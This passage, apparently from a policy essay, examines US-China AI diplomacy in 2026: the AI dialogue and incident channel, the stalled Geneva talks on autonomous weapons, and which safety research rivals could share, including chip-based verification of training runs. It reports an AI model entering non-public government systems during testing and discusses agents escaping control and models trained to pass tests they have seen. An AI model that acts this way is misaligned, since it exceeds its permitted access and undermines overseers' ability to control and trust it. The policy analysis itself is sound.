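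The renewed agreement is narrower. It covers basic research between government agencies and adds rules on data sharing and researcher safety. American officials said it excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing. The two governments thus had an existing framework for joint research but did not use it for AI, a technology they were competing over. University researchers do not need the agreement to write papers together, and American and Chinese AI researchers often do.

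### The dialogue and the incident channel

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such talks under Trump.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and they agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents. now 財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent also wanted protocols to give both sides a common view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state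 groups.

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington later that week. The American text below comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese text from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
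| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, published the same weekend, did not use the new term. The change is harmless if everyone treats "super intelligence" as another name for AI, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that hardly any accident needed reporting. Drexler expected this kind of confusion in arms talks.

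The texts also leave out most of what officials would need to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or how the other side should respond to a warning.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". China's public summary listed neither topic.

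Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the round of AI talks took place. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for November.

### Why they began with information

None of these steps is arms control or joint development:

| Step | Why it is not arms control | Why it is not joint development |
|---|---|---|
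| Nuclear statement, 2024 | It states a shared principle, with no binding limit and no verification | The two sides build nothing together |
| Science agreement, renewed 2024 | It limits no weapon | It allows joint research but leaves out AI |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | It limits no model, chip or use | The two sides exchange views, not designs |
| Incident channel, 2026 | It asks for warnings after an accident and does not restrict what caused it | It needs a way to communicate and little shared technology |

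Both governments had rejected limits before the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called an American executive's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other, which is Grieco's problem of relative gains. A joint laboratory would have been even harder for the American government, which restricts sales of AI chips to China. That left exchanging information, which required neither a Senate vote nor any company's consent.

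In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and testing, according to EconoTimes. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government might reasonably mistake it for an American attack. A quick call between the two governments could prevent retaliation, and the American government would want the same call if a Chinese model broke into an American system.

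Washington and Moscow also agreed on ways to communicate before they limited their weapons. They set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, a threshold that was easy to state. But Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for an AI incident and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

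A government may also prefer not to report an AI accident, because reporting one means admitting that a laboratory lost control of its model and may reveal what the model can do. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. An AI accident may leave no such trace abroad, which would make it easier to hide.

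A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Perhaps for that reason, the two militaries agreed at the September summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw such steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

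### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Support for regulating autonomous weapons looked broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty ready by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria and Panama, wanted to finish in 2027. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer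 Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. States will "elaborate by consensus" a text that may impose no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. The experts have until 2028 to write the text and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

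Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian blamed Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the United States as well. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny reported that both countries were trying to block binding rules. China has been more favourable to a treaty, but in 2018 it said it would support a ban only on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing them.

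Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue within about four months of agreeing to it, while the Geneva talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. This only weakly supports the view that cooperation is easier than arms control, because the dialogue doesn't require either side to give anything up. The number of parties also affects how quickly talks progress. A majority of the countries in Geneva could write a treaty outside those talks, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty.

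Verification would be a problem even if every government signed. The difference between a drone that waits for a human order and one that does not may be a software update, so an inspector could count every drone in a warehouse and still not know which kind they were.

### What rivals could safely do together

If talks continue, the two governments will have to decide how much technical work to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues examined this in a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They argue that it makes little sense to call cooperation on AI safety simply good or dangerous, because the risk depends on the area. They judge each area by three risks:

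- The work might advance dangerous capabilities, including the rival's.
- It might expose sensitive information.
- It might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

The paper concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together. The table applies the paper's criteria in simplified form, and its entries are illustrations rather than the paper's own ratings.

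| Area | Advances a rival's AI? | Exposes secrets? | Opportunity for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Little | Little during research, more during inspections | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols for testing and reporting | Little | Little, if they leave out details of particular models | Little |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Yes, since a good test shows developers what to improve | Yes, if partners test their best models | A partner could train a model to pass tests it has seen |
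| Shared systems, such as identity checks for AI agents | Little | Some, since they may carry users' data | A partner could use them to spy or disrupt |
| Methods for making models follow instructions | Yes, since an obedient model is also more useful | Some | Little |

The entry on following instructions has a well-known precedent in training from human feedback. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI do what people want, and companies then used it to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A government that shared the next such method with a rival might help the rival's industry as much as it improved anyone's safety.

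To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions whose answers are dangerous. A rival that saw the questions and the scores would learn a good deal about both biological weapons and the model. The two governments could more safely compare how they organise testing, such as how long testers get with a model before release and who can stop the release. Bessent's "best practices" for testing could mean sharing either kind of information.

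Verification does well on these criteria because rivals can develop a method in the open, on models that neither cares about. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one for training runs:

1. Each AI chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
3. The owner has to show a training record that accounts for each fingerprint, and inspectors can repeat parts of the training to check it.

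If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips were involved, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. American and Chinese engineers could test all this on a small public model without learning how to build a better one. The third risk remains, because each side would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the chips or the checking software. Both would probably want to examine every component, or make their own to a common standard, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Apollo-Soyuz docking gear. Inspecting real data centres would also bring back the dangers of openness that Coe and Vaynman describe.

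RAND is more cautious. In its paper that drew on the history of locks for nuclear weapons, it suggested that talks on procedures and incident reporting may be safer than technical work because they are less likely to pass on know-how. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, would go slightly further and start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust may hinder even those. The September agreement follows RAND's order. It also leaves the work on verification undone, so the governments would have no tested way to verify limits if they later wanted them.

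### What Chinese experts want to discuss

Chinese commentators generally want the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. Before the May summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. After the September summit, a commentary carried by China Economic Net (2026) proposed joint research for the public good, better ways to assess risk, and agreement on where people should not use AI. It also criticized technology and trade barriers for raising the cost of innovation, which suggests that some in China see the dialogue as a way to argue against American export controls.

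The Chinese government has been careful not to let the dialogue replace wider talks. According to Sputnik (2026), a foreign reporter suggested to the foreign ministry that the new channel reflected the narrower American approach of safety and warnings, whereas China had long favoured broad multilateral rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither accepted nor denied this. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he said China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel. A deal between the two leading AI powers would be easier to reach than a global one, but China presents itself as the advocate of countries that such a deal would leave out.

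Some Chinese scientists have gone further than either government. In March 2024 a group that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao met Western colleagues in Beijing, and together they proposed five limits on AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers about such behaviour. The scientists agreed on these limits in a few days, but they did not have to say how a government would check that its rival was complying.

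The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the next topic of the dialogue should be what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies without sharing a model or opening a laboratory to the other. But if the checks were expensive or slow, each would want to know that the other's companies were carrying them out, and the two governments would then have to discuss verification.
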